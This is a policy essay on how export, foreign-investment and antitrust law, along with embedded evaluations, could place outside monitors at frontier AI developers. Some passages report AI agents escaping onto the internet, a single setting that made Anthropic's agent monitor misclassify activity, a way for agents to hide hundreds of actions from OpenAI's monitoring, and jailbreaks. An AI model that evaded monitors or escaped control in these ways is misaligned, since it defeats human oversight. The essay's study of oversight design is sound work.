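Rules from 2022 and 2023 require a licence to send advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to China and some other countries. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to send China chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, and began considering them case by case. One condition was that an independent American laboratory test the chips, which shows that BIS is willing to require outside technical checks even when there has been no violation. But those tests measure the chips' performance, not what a developer does with them.

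A developer could break the chip rules by moving servers to a foreign data centre without a required licence. Renting out the same servers is less clearly a violation, because a Chinese company can use American chips over the internet without taking possession of them, and BIS generally leaves much of this activity uncontrolled. BIS warned in May 2025 that a company may still need a licence if it knows that its computing power will help train a model for weapons of mass destruction or for military intelligence in China. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS broader authority over remote use, but the bill still needed the Senate's approval.

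#### Technology and foreign staff

Showing controlled technical information to a foreign national in the United States also generally counts as an export to that person's country. The rule does not apply to permanent US residents. It matters most to developers that design their own advanced chips, since they may need a licence before some of their engineers can see the designs. Information that a company has published, such as a public research paper, is generally exempt.

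#### Model weights

The diffusion rule covered unpublished weights of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, the same threshold that the three state AI laws use. As long as BIS does not enforce that control, a developer does not need a licence just because a model is very powerful.

A transfer can still be illegal because of who receives it. BIS keeps an Entity List of organisations that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, and companies generally need a licence to send them even ordinary American software. Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, has been on the list since January 2025. If an American developer gave Zhipu the weights of a closed model without a licence, BIS would have a strong basis for a case, although it has not publicly tested how these rules apply to weights.

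Cadence's settlement shows how easily this kind of transfer can happen. The company had procedures for cutting off customers added to the Entity List, but gaps in its systems let Huawei, SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron keep downloading software. BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* counts these downloads as exports, even though the customers never received the keys needed to use most of the software. A developer that distributes coding tools or model files could make the same mistake.

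Theft of a model's weights by foreign hackers would be a much weaker basis for a case than a download from the developer's own website, because BIS would have to explain how the developer itself had exported the weights or caused the export. Careless security might support that argument.

### What an export auditor would examine

An export auditor at an AI company would check whether it screened its customers, obtained licences and kept proper records. The auditor could ask where the company stores its weights, who can copy them and whether foreign offices have access. These questions would be central if the settlement arose from an unauthorised transfer of weights, and a future BIS control on weights would give the auditor a clearer reason to ask them.

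Some of this work would overlap with containment. Suppose an agent that escaped onto the internet, as OpenAI's did, could also read controlled chip designs. An export auditor should want to know what the agent had copied and where it had sent the files, and might find the open connection that a safety monitor would also look for.

An auditor appointed under an export settlement would have no reason to test whether a model could plan a cyberattack or deceive its evaluators, because export law is about where technology goes and who receives it. A developer could keep a dangerous model inside the United States, protect its weights perfectly and pass every export audit while its AI agents broke into other American companies. BIS could negotiate broader terms if a company agreed, but its settlements with Seagate, Cadence and Applied Materials go little beyond export compliance.

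### Agreements over foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. If a deal creates a risk, CFIUS can make its approval conditional on a mitigation agreement, a binding contract between the companies and the government, even if no one has broken the law. If no agreement would be enough, the president can block the deal or order the investor to sell.

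A mitigation agreement can restrict a foreign investor's access to technology and require the company to have government-approved security officers and pay for an outside monitor or auditor. CFIUS can penalise a company for breaking the agreement. In 2024 it announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile, whose main owner is German, for failing to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and to report some incidents promptly. T-Mobile had accepted those duties in a 2018 agreement connected with its merger with Sprint.

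#### TikTok's proposed monitors

The draft agreement between CFIUS and TikTok is the best-documented plan for outside oversight of a complex algorithm. TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, submitted a detailed version in August 2022. A new American subsidiary, whose directors would have needed government approval, would have controlled US users' data. Oracle would have stored the data and inspected TikTok's source code, while independent monitors and auditors checked compliance. The government could have ordered a temporary shutdown of the American service for certain breaches.

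The Biden administration rejected the plan because officials did not trust ByteDance to comply and doubted that the government and its outside partners could detect violations in time. The Justice Department later told a court that TikTok's source code had about two billion lines and that Oracle had estimated a review would take three years. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

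The same problem would arise at an AI developer. A model changes with each round of training, and reading its source code reveals little about what it has learned to do, so a monitor would need to test the model and watch the systems around it. The comparison with TikTok is imperfect because CFIUS feared that a hostile government might control TikTok's owner. An American developer with a minority investor from an allied country would be easier to trust, and its monitor would have less to do.

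#### Could investment in an AI developer trigger a monitor?

CFIUS can review any deal that would give a foreign investor control of an American business. Since 2020 it can also review smaller investments in companies that make critical technologies, run critical infrastructure or hold sensitive personal data. It can review these smaller investments only if the investor gets something beyond shares, such as a board seat, access to unpublished technical information or a role in important decisions. An ordinary foreign fund that bought a few Anthropic shares on the Nasdaq would generally fall outside these rules.

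Frontier developers have raised money from foreign investors that CFIUS might want to examine. SoftBank of Japan and Abu Dhabi's MGX have invested in OpenAI, and Anthropic's 2025 backers included Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. Foreign money alone does not give CFIUS authority over a minority investment, so the investors' rights matter more than the amount they invest. CFIUS can open a review after a deal closes if the parties never asked for clearance. It keeps its reviews confidential, so the public might not know if it had already reviewed any of these deals.

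The withdrawal of the weights rule probably makes such a review harder to justify. Federal law defines critical technologies partly by reference to export controls, so the rule would have strengthened the argument that a frontier model is one. A developer could still qualify for review if it designs controlled chips or holds health information about more than a million people.

CFIUS might also prefer to remove the investor, because a sale ends the government's concern without years of supervision. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that the US government had forced a Saudi Aramco venture fund to sell its stake in Rain AI, a chip start-up backed by Sam Altman. A developer could usually find another investor, so it would have little reason to accept a monitor to keep one shareholder.

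Current policy also discourages long monitorships. In February 2025 President Trump directed agencies to stop using "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" mitigation agreements and to favour concrete steps that companies could complete within a set time. But the policy hasn't ruled out lasting oversight. In June 2025 his administration approved Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel after the companies signed an agreement giving the government a "golden share" with a veto over certain decisions.

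A monitor would be most plausible if a foreign state fund wanted a board seat and technical access at a frontier developer. CFIUS could approve the investment on condition that an outsider regularly checked whether anyone connected with the fund had obtained model weights or unreleased research. By law, the conditions must address risks that arise from the investment. CFIUS could therefore justify inspections of access logs and weight security, but would struggle to justify tests for dangerous model behaviour unrelated to the foreign investor.

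## What have technical committees and trustees in competition cases achieved?

The closest precedent for monitoring an AI developer comes from competition cases, in which outside engineers have examined software companies for years at a time. At Microsoft, they found serious faults in the technical documents that the company had to supply to rivals, but fixing them took years. Google now has a similar committee, so one frontier AI developer is already under court-ordered technical oversight, though only to protect competition.

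### Microsoft's technical committee

In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia then approved a settlement in its *Final Judgment* (2002). The judgment required Microsoft, among other things, to license its communications protocols, the rules by which Windows computers exchange information with Microsoft's servers, so that other companies could build servers that worked with Windows. It also created a technical committee of three software experts to check Microsoft's compliance.

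The Justice Department and nine states proposed Harry Saal for the technical committee, and Microsoft proposed Franklin Fite, according to IT World Canada. Saal and Fite had to choose the third member, and Microsoft's *U.S. Antitrust Case* lists Edward Stritter's nomination in January 2003. The committee could hire engineers at Microsoft's expense if the government plaintiffs approved, and it had a permanent office on the company's campus. Its members could interview employees, inspect documents and systems, and read and experiment with the source code.

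In return, the committee's members signed confidentiality agreements and could not speak publicly about their work. If the plaintiffs took Microsoft back to court, they could not use the committee's findings as evidence or call its members to testify. That probably made Microsoft's engineers more willing to talk, but the plaintiffs would have had to prove every breach again from other evidence.

The committee came to work mostly on the protocol documentation. Its engineers tested the documents by writing software from them, as a licensee would, and recorded whatever was missing, wrong or unclear. They found so many problems that in 2006 Microsoft agreed to rewrite the documentation. That year the Department of Justice told the court that the protocol duties would run until November 2009 instead of November 2007, and that Microsoft would not oppose the plaintiffs if they asked for three more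 years.

In January 2008, at the request of a group of states, the judge extended most of the other terms to November 2009 as well. She said the reason was the long delay in producing usable documentation, and that she was not punishing Microsoft. Another extension kept the judgment in force until May 2011, so a settlement meant to last five years lasted eight and a half.

The same method could work at an AI company. An outsider could follow a developer's written procedure for a safety test and see whether it produced the published result, since a procedure can look complete and still leave out a step that changes the outcome.

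In 2008 Microsoft published more than 30,000 pages of protocol documentation free online. The technical committee deserves some of the credit, but European regulators were demanding similar information at the same time. Windows still dominated personal computers when the judgment expired, which is a fair criticism of the settlement but less so of the committee, which was responsible for checking compliance with terms it had not chosen.

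### Why Europe's trustee lost his powers

In 2004 the European Commission found that Microsoft had withheld information that makers of rival servers needed. It fined the company €497 million, ordered it to disclose the information, and required a monitoring trustee to check that it complied. In October 2005 the Commission chose Neil Barrett, a British computer scientist, as trustee from candidates whom Microsoft had proposed.

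Barrett concluded that programmers could not build a working product from Microsoft's documentation. The Commission relied partly on his work when it fined Microsoft another €280.5 million in July 2006 for failing to comply. It had his finding within months and imposed the fine within a year, which is faster than most oversight in American cases.

In September 2007 the EU's General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, upheld the main findings against Microsoft but annulled part of the order on the trustee. The Commission had wanted the trustee to have access to Microsoft's staff, documents, premises and source code independently of the Commission, with no end date. The court held that the Commission could hire an expert to advise it while it used its own investigative powers, but could not delegate those powers. It also found no legal basis for making Microsoft pay for the trustee,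 since checking compliance was the Commission's own job.

The ruling therefore limited what the Commission could impose on an unwilling company, but the Commission could still accept a trustee whom a company offered and paid for as part of a settlement. In 2009 the Commission replaced the full-time trustee monitoring Microsoft with technical consultants it could call on when needed.

### Trustees by agreement and experts by statute

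The Commission's approval of Google's purchase of Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers, shows how much a company may concede to get a deal approved. In December 2020 Google promised, among other things, to keep Fitbit users' health data out of its advertising business for at least ten years. It also accepted a trustee with access to its records, staff, facilities and technical information, who could bring in technical experts and share reports with Ireland's data-protection regulator. An AI developer could similarly agree to let a competition trustee share reports with the EU's AI Office, although the trustee would still be checking the competition promises.

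The Commission usually wants a trustee, and a Microsoft case without one shows why. In 2009 Microsoft promised to offer European Windows users a choice of web browsers, and it reported on its own compliance. From May 2011 to July 2012, the choice screen failed to appear for about 15 million users. The Commission fined Microsoft €561 million in 2013. An outsider could have caught the failure on the first day by installing the new version of Windows. When Microsoft settled a later case about Teams in 2025, the Commission required a trustee.

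The Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 law for the largest online platforms, deals with part of the problem from 2007. It lets the Commission appoint independent experts and auditors to help it monitor a company, even if the company objects. The experts assist the Commission and have no separate powers. The AI Act takes a similar approach to expert evaluations of models.

The DMA already affects AI companies. A decision on Google's search data gives rival search engines and AI chatbots five years of access at prices based on cost (Rijo, 2026, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*). The companies that license the data must pass external audits from January 2027. The rival search engine DuckDuckGo asked who would check Google's self-reported cost and filtering figures (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*). The Commission could send its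 own experts to check them, but that power is weaker than a duty to have the figures audited.

### Google's technical committee

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising. He refused to make the company sell its Chrome browser, but ordered it to share search data and supply search results to qualified competitors. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) created a technical committee modelled on the one in the Microsoft case, with some stronger terms.

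| | Microsoft (2002) | Google search (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Three experts in software design and programming | Five experts, in fields that can include AI, economics and data security |
| Selection | The plaintiffs and Microsoft chose one each, and those two chose another | The federal government, a group of states and Google choose one each, and a majority of those three choose two more |
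| Recent employment that normally rules someone out | Microsoft or a competitor in the past year | Google or a competitor in the past six months |
| Regular reports to the plaintiffs | Every six months | Every three months for three years, then every six months |
| Findings as evidence | Not allowed | Allowed when a plaintiff enforces the judgment, but not in other cases |
| Original length | Five years | Six years |

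The committee at Google can interview employees, inspect documents and premises, and use any system that Google's staff can use, within reason. It can study the company's source code and algorithms. It must tell the plaintiffs immediately if it has reason to believe that Google is breaking the judgment or trying to get around it. Google pays the committee's bills, and failing to pay promptly is a violation.

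Google wanted a committee with a narrower, technical role. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Judge Mehta refused because Microsoft's committee had held many of the same investigative powers. But he gave Google a broad right to bring objections to him, though he doubted that the two sides would raise only important ones.

Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Google over its Android app store, and the 2024 injunction in that case provided for a different kind of technical committee. Its three members were to help resolve technical disputes over Google's duty to open the store to competitors. Epic chose one of them, so a private company that wins a competition case can also get an outside technical body and a say in who sits on it. The committee's role was mainly to help settle disputes, and it had no inspection powers comparable to the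 search committee's.

### How far the Google judgment covers AI

The judgment covers generative AI products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics, and it names the Gemini app as an example. Google cannot require a phone maker to install Gemini as a condition of licensing the Play app store, or pay a phone maker to keep a rival chatbot off its phones. If Google pays for Gemini to be the default assistant in a browser, the agreement can last at most a year.

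Mehta included AI because he did not want Google's power in search to carry over into chatbots. The plaintiffs had proposed covering any product that used generative AI, but he thought this would include products unrelated to the violation. His narrower definition also limits the committee, which could examine Gemini's contracts and how Google installs it on phones, and perhaps Gemini's code if a complaint made that necessary. The committee would need a similar competition reason to get access to Gemini's weights or training systems.

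The judgment does not address dangerous capabilities or containment. If an engineer on the committee found a serious weakness in a system that held an unreleased model, the engineer could tell Google, the plaintiffs and the court, but not the public. The plaintiffs include California, New York and Illinois, the three states with frontier AI laws. These states could not use the committee's report in a lawsuit under those laws, although they might open their own investigations. Google would probably argue that the confidentiality rules prevented the states from acting on what the committee had told them.

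Staffing the committee could also be difficult. The judgment treats other companies with broad question-answering AI products as Google's competitors. Committee members and their consultants cannot work for those companies while they serve or for a year afterwards, unless the court agrees. This protects trade secrets, but it would exclude safety researchers who also evaluate models at OpenAI or Anthropic.

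### Delay, cost and dependence on the company

The Google judgment took effect on 3 February 2026, so a template for the search-results licence was due in early April. By late May the committee had not set out licence terms or privacy safeguards, and Google did not yet have to share any data, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). In October, Mehta said at a hearing that he was concerned about how long the preparations were taking (Koenig, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*, 2026).

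It would be unfair to blame the committee alone, because the government plaintiffs make many of the decisions under the judgment after consulting it. Google has told the court that the plaintiffs' proposals go beyond what Mehta ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*. Some of the questions are also hard, such as how to remove personal details from Google's search data, which reveals what people look for, while keeping the data useful.

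The committee has since helped with at least one disagreement. In November it told Mehta that Google could supply search results to AI companies while blocking their use for "grounding", which means basing a model's answers on outside material (Koenig (2026), in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). A judge would struggle to settle that question by listening to each side's paid experts.

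Slow oversight would do more harm at an AI company than it did at Microsoft. A protocol from 2002 was still useful to Microsoft's rivals in 2007, but an AI developer may replace a model several times in five years. A safety committee would therefore need to start inspecting before the parties had agreed on every procedure.

Companies also complain about cost. Apple's monitor in the e-books case billed about $138,000 for his first two weeks, and Apple accused him of exceeding his assignment. The courts kept him in place, though an appeals court stressed the limits of his role. Judges can deal with excessive bills without ending oversight. Google, for example, may challenge unreasonable expenses, but it must put the disputed money in escrow and prove its case.

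A monitor's dependence on information from the company is harder to fix. Outsiders need the company's engineers to explain unfamiliar systems, and those engineers know far more about them than any committee does. The best remedy from the Microsoft cases is independent testing. The American committee and the European trustee both tested Microsoft's documentation by trying to use it, so Microsoft could not satisfy them just by certifying that the documentation was complete.

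A committee can also enforce a court's judgment perfectly and still change very little. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, argues that the limits on Google's contracts are unlikely to work because Google can still pay to be the default search engine. Sharma has more hope for the requirements that Google share data and search results, if the details are right. The committee can influence those details, but it cannot ban the payments.

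### The appeal and the advertising case

Google has asked the appeals court in Washington to throw out the whole ruling, or at least to stop AI companies from receiving its data. The federal government and the states want the court to consider banning Google's default payments (Perlman (2026), in *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban*). The court will hear arguments in January 2027 (Perlman (2026), in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*). If Google wins completely, the committee will lose its legal basis. If it wins only on data for AI companies, the committee could still check whether Google follows the rules about Gemini.

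Google may soon come under more outside oversight in a separate case about advertising technology. Judge Leonie Brinkema decided on remedies in September 2026 and required six years of oversight by both a compliance monitor and a technical committee, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). In October the two sides were still disputing who would monitor Google (Koenig (2026), in *DOJ, Google Differ On Ad Tech Fix Timing, Oversight*). This oversight would have even less to do with AI safety than the search committee's work does.

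### Which case could reach another developer?

A government or competitor would have to show that a developer had abused market power or made an unlawful agreement, not just that it had the best model. A more plausible case would involve an exclusive contract, or a large platform that kept rival AI products out.

Some disputes already fit that description. In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued Apple and OpenAI over the deal that put ChatGPT into iPhones. That December the European Commission began investigating whether Meta was unfairly keeping rival AI chatbots out of WhatsApp. A technical committee or trustee in such a case would examine how outside products connect to the platform. California will have its own ban on monopolisation from 2027, according to Legal 500, so its attorney general could bring a case of this kind under state law.

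Competition law could also work against some safety measures. Legal 500 reports a new lawsuit alleging that leading developers coordinated to slow technological progress. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that price competition would endanger the public and that they could therefore agree not to compete on price. Developers who agreed with each other to pause might likewise struggle to defend the pause on safety grounds. A monitor appointed after such a case could be checking that they did not coordinate again. A developer that slowed down independently would not have this problem.

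### Could a competition court add safety duties?

A judge could not lawfully attach a general safety programme to a competition judgment over the company's objection. A competition remedy has to end the unlawful conduct, deprive the company of what it gained, or prevent the conduct from recurring. In September 2025, Judge Mehta refused to make Google report its investments because the requirement was unrelated to its anticompetitive conduct (ruling reproduced in Picker (2025), in *Antitrust*). He also rejected two other proposed terms as too vague. An order to develop AI safely would probably fail on both grounds.

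A judge can more easily justify safety or security conditions when the competition remedy itself creates a danger. Google's competitors must meet security standards, accept privacy audits and pose no risk to national security before they receive its data. If a court ordered an AI developer to give rivals access to a powerful model, the court could justify similar conditions, and perhaps checks for misuse by the recipients. That reasoning would not extend to the developer's unrelated experiments.

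An antitrust violation could also involve safety. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies accepted an order against such agreements. If AI developers secretly agreed not to compete on safeguards, a court could forbid the agreement and appoint someone to check that it had ended. The court would find it harder to justify telling each company which safeguards to build.

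A settlement could still include safety duties, although a federal judge must decide whether a Justice Department competition settlement is in the public interest. A state with both competition and consumer-protection claims could negotiate a single settlement, with one technical team to check compliance. The consumer-protection claims would give the state a legal basis for testing safety, and the competition claims would add to its leverage.

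## What would a monitor need to see, and what do developers already let outsiders see?

If a state settled its claims against OpenAI and sent in a technical team, the team would need access to models, test records, alerts and staff. It would also need an order that turned OpenAI's promises into duties specific enough for the team to tell whether OpenAI had breached them. Outsiders have examined some of this material at OpenAI and Anthropic since March 2026 and found faults, but the companies invited them and controlled what they could see.

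### One promise, written as a monitor's mandate

OpenAI's promise to have sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model at the "High" capability level is an example of what a monitor would need to check. In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if, roughly, it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or find and exploit valuable software flaws without much help.

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, describe three ways to check whether a company follows its own framework. A reviewer can apply the text as written, break it into individual controls and check each one, or judge how mature the company's processes are. Individual controls would suit a monitor best, because a judge can decide whether a particular safeguard was running on a particular day. For OpenAI's promise, an order could set these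 terms:

| Part of the mandate | What the order could require |
|---|---|
| Obligation | OpenAI may not release a model at the "High" level in cybersecurity until the listed safeguards are running and have passed the listed tests |
| Capability rating | The monitor may check OpenAI's rating of the model and repeat the tests behind it |
| Documents | Launch approvals, risk assessments, earlier drafts and written objections from staff |
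| Models | The exact version and settings that customers will get, and a version without safeguards |
| Logs | Complete records of tests, alerts and responses, including tests that staff abandoned |
| Staff | Private interviews with anyone who worked on the tests or the launch decision |
| Breach | A missing safeguard, a failed test or a launch before the tests were complete |
| Report | The full report to the state and OpenAI's safety committee on the same day, urgent findings within 24 hours, and a redacted version for the public |

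OpenAI decides whether a model has reached "High", so the monitor has to be able to check that rating. Otherwise the company could escape the whole duty by rating the model too low.

Complete logs matter just as much. Homewood and colleagues distinguish how a company says it governs itself, what its procedures are, what its staff do in practice, and what its technical systems show. A monitor who saw only the policies and procedures might have given OpenAI a good report in June 2026. The monitor would have needed the on-call staff's own records to find out how they handled the alert.

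The order needs a numerical test for breach. Suppose OpenAI claims that its safeguards let through no more than 1 per cent of requests for help with a cyberattack, and the monitor sends 500 new requests of the same kind. If the true rate were 1 per cent, about five would get through on average, and 12 or more would get through in only about one test in 200. The order could therefore treat 12 as a failure. But real attackers don't choose their requests at random, and they will reuse any trick that works, so the monitor should also give skilled testers a fixed period to look for a reliable way around the safeguards. OpenAI should have to fix whatever they find before launch.

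Testing the exact launch version can be hard to arrange. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, could not properly check the final safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said that it had fixed an earlier problem and that its own testers had confirmed the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. (A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards.) That may well be true, but AISI could not confirm it, so under the mandate above OpenAI would have had to delay the release.

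### Vague wording and changeable promises

Many promises would give a monitor much less to work with. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes three developers' frameworks on outside evaluation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind use outside evaluators "as appropriate", and OpenAI will do so "when available and feasible". If a monitor had to enforce OpenAI's wording after the GPT-5.5 launch, OpenAI could answer that a full outside test had not been feasible in the time available. The monitor could dispute the timetable but would struggle to show a breach.

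Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing optional language with "if-then" commitments, which state what will trigger an action. A developer could promise, for example, that if a model completes an attack on a defended test network, an outside team will get two weeks with the launch version. A monitor could use a test log and a calendar to check whether the developer kept that promise.

Even a clear promise is little use to a monitor if the company can withdraw it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. A monitor appointed that January to enforce the old promise would have needed to determine by March how far ahead Anthropic was, which depends partly on what its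 competitors have built in secret.

There is a serious argument for the change, since a company that pauses alone may let a less careful one overtake it. But the change also shows how little a monitor could rely on a duty to follow "the framework as amended". Some promises can also weaken without amendment. Homewood and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Meta define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors have already released.

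An order could avoid both problems by copying the promise into its own text. The developer could strengthen its safeguards at any time but would need the authority's agreement to weaken them. The developer would need a quick answer to such a request, because a safeguard designed for one model may be useless or harmful for the next. The state frontier laws let the developer decide whether to weaken a safeguard.

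### What invited outsiders found before the pledges

In March 2026 one METR researcher spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues describe this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. The researcher found that changing a single software setting could make the system misclassify an agent's activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An evaluator who had only sent questions to Claude from outside would probably have missed it.

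OpenAI hosted a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August, separate from METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

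OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. METR and Redwood had agreed that OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and could not independently disclose what it removed. A monitor would have to give the authority the full report and would normally return to test the fixes.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack had a different weakness. According to Charnock and colleagues, the researchers could not question the model or directly access data from the relevant infrastructure. They could therefore reconstruct what the agents did but could not rerun the events to test an explanation.

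### The September pledges and the White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He presented them as a way to verify that developers follow their stated safety practices. Sam Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI. Taken literally, such access would let them read internal messages, talk to staff and investigate anything that looked odd.

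The White House accord came later that month, and its term on outside auditors is not legally enforceable. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has linked its November agreements to the accord, under which OpenAI says it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. thezvi noticed that OpenAI cited the accord but not Altman's stronger pledge, and took this as a sign that the company might be retreating from that pledge.

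### OpenAI's November agreements

The four organisations have quite different jobs, which OpenAI calls a first phase.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Time and access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer's controls, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff |
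| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | Samples of model versions, test records and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected tests and safety documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to help find and correct faults | Embedded researchers with "deep access" to internal models and systems |

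METR can set its own priorities within the selected training run. OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than the survey METR had proposed. The two have agreed in principle on a wider review of monitoring but have not settled its scope. Goodfire's work is the least like a monitor's because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns.

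Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the pilot in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and workspace. A longer assessment with broader access should follow in early 2027.

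Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI can ask it to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Under these terms, it could not have published its findings if it had examined the unreleased model behind most of the July attack. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee receives the complete report. California could use its regular meetings with OpenAI to ask what the committee learned, but Transluce's published terms don't require anyone to give the state the report.

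Apollo can publish two reports and explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the limits of Apollo's work essential. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But if an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. This protects OpenAI from rumours but also gives it some control over the evidence that a monitor would most want to hear privately.

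### How far the other companies have got

Anthropic was first to host an outsider and has committed to a continuing arrangement. In November, METR also published an assessment of how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment prompted calls for new regulation and concern that leading companies were close to having AI build more powerful AI on its own. Public reporting up to early December does not show that Anthropic had announced a set of standing agreements like OpenAI's.

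The other companies have mostly offered support in principle. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, have backed embedded assessment in general terms, according to Charnock and colleagues. Google has worked on the narrower problem of letting outsiders test a model without showing Google their questions. By early December, there was no public sign that Google, Meta, Nvidia or xAI had embedded evaluators on terms like those at OpenAI. The accord's December deadline for auditors will make their progress easier to judge.

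### The argument over access

OpenAI argued for outside testing well before the July attack. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that such tests help validate the company's safety claims and protect against blind spots. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), also from OpenAI, focuses on how to design valid tests for systems that no longer behave like simple chatbots.

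OpenAI defends the November terms by saying that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation. It told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The company also has a practical reason to be careful, since an evaluator who moves to a competitor could take valuable knowledge with them.

Developers who volunteer for outside evaluation also take a legal risk. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that invites evaluators may therefore create evidence for people who later sue it, while a competitor that refuses does not. This is a good reason to go slowly, but a stronger reason to require every large developer to accept the same scrutiny.

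Critics say OpenAI has not given what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves the assessors' staff and can choose whom they interview. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The article contrasted these terms with METR's view that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

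According to thezvi, OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report, ostensibly for inappropriately sharing information in an outside collaboration. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman had already publicly promised. The dismissals, justified or not, could make other employees more cautious about speaking to assessors.

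The critics are right about the pledge, and Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. A six-week study of OpenAI's alignment tests could still find serious gaps in them without access to the company's Slack messages. The more important omission for oversight, which thezvi identified, is that none of the four projects is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

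Narrow assessments could also reassure people too much. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the civil-liberties group CDT, warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. OpenAI might cite its assessors in court as a reason not to appoint a monitor, even though nobody had asked them to examine the conduct in dispute.

### What a legal order would add

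At present, if OpenAI refuses Transluce's request for a document, Transluce can complain to executives and the safety committee, and eventually tell the public. A monitor with a legal right of access could take the refusal to the authority or the court. Facebook's privacy assessor and Google's technical committee already have rights of access.

The order should also stop the company from getting rid of a monitor it finds inconvenient. Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses as one way to reassure developers, which could let a company withdraw from an assessment before the evaluators publish. A monitor would be of little use if the company could withdraw like this. An order could instead require the court's permission to remove the monitor and forbid the company from cutting off access or payment during a dispute. It should also protect employees by barring retaliation and stating that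 confidentiality agreements do not prevent them from speaking to the monitor.

Finally, a judge could penalize OpenAI for ignoring a court order by fining it or holding it in contempt, and might delay a release until it complied. If OpenAI ignores an embedded evaluator's recommendations, the evaluator can only try to persuade the company or publicize the refusal. Sanctions are the most direct way to make a monitor's findings affect decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on real decisions.

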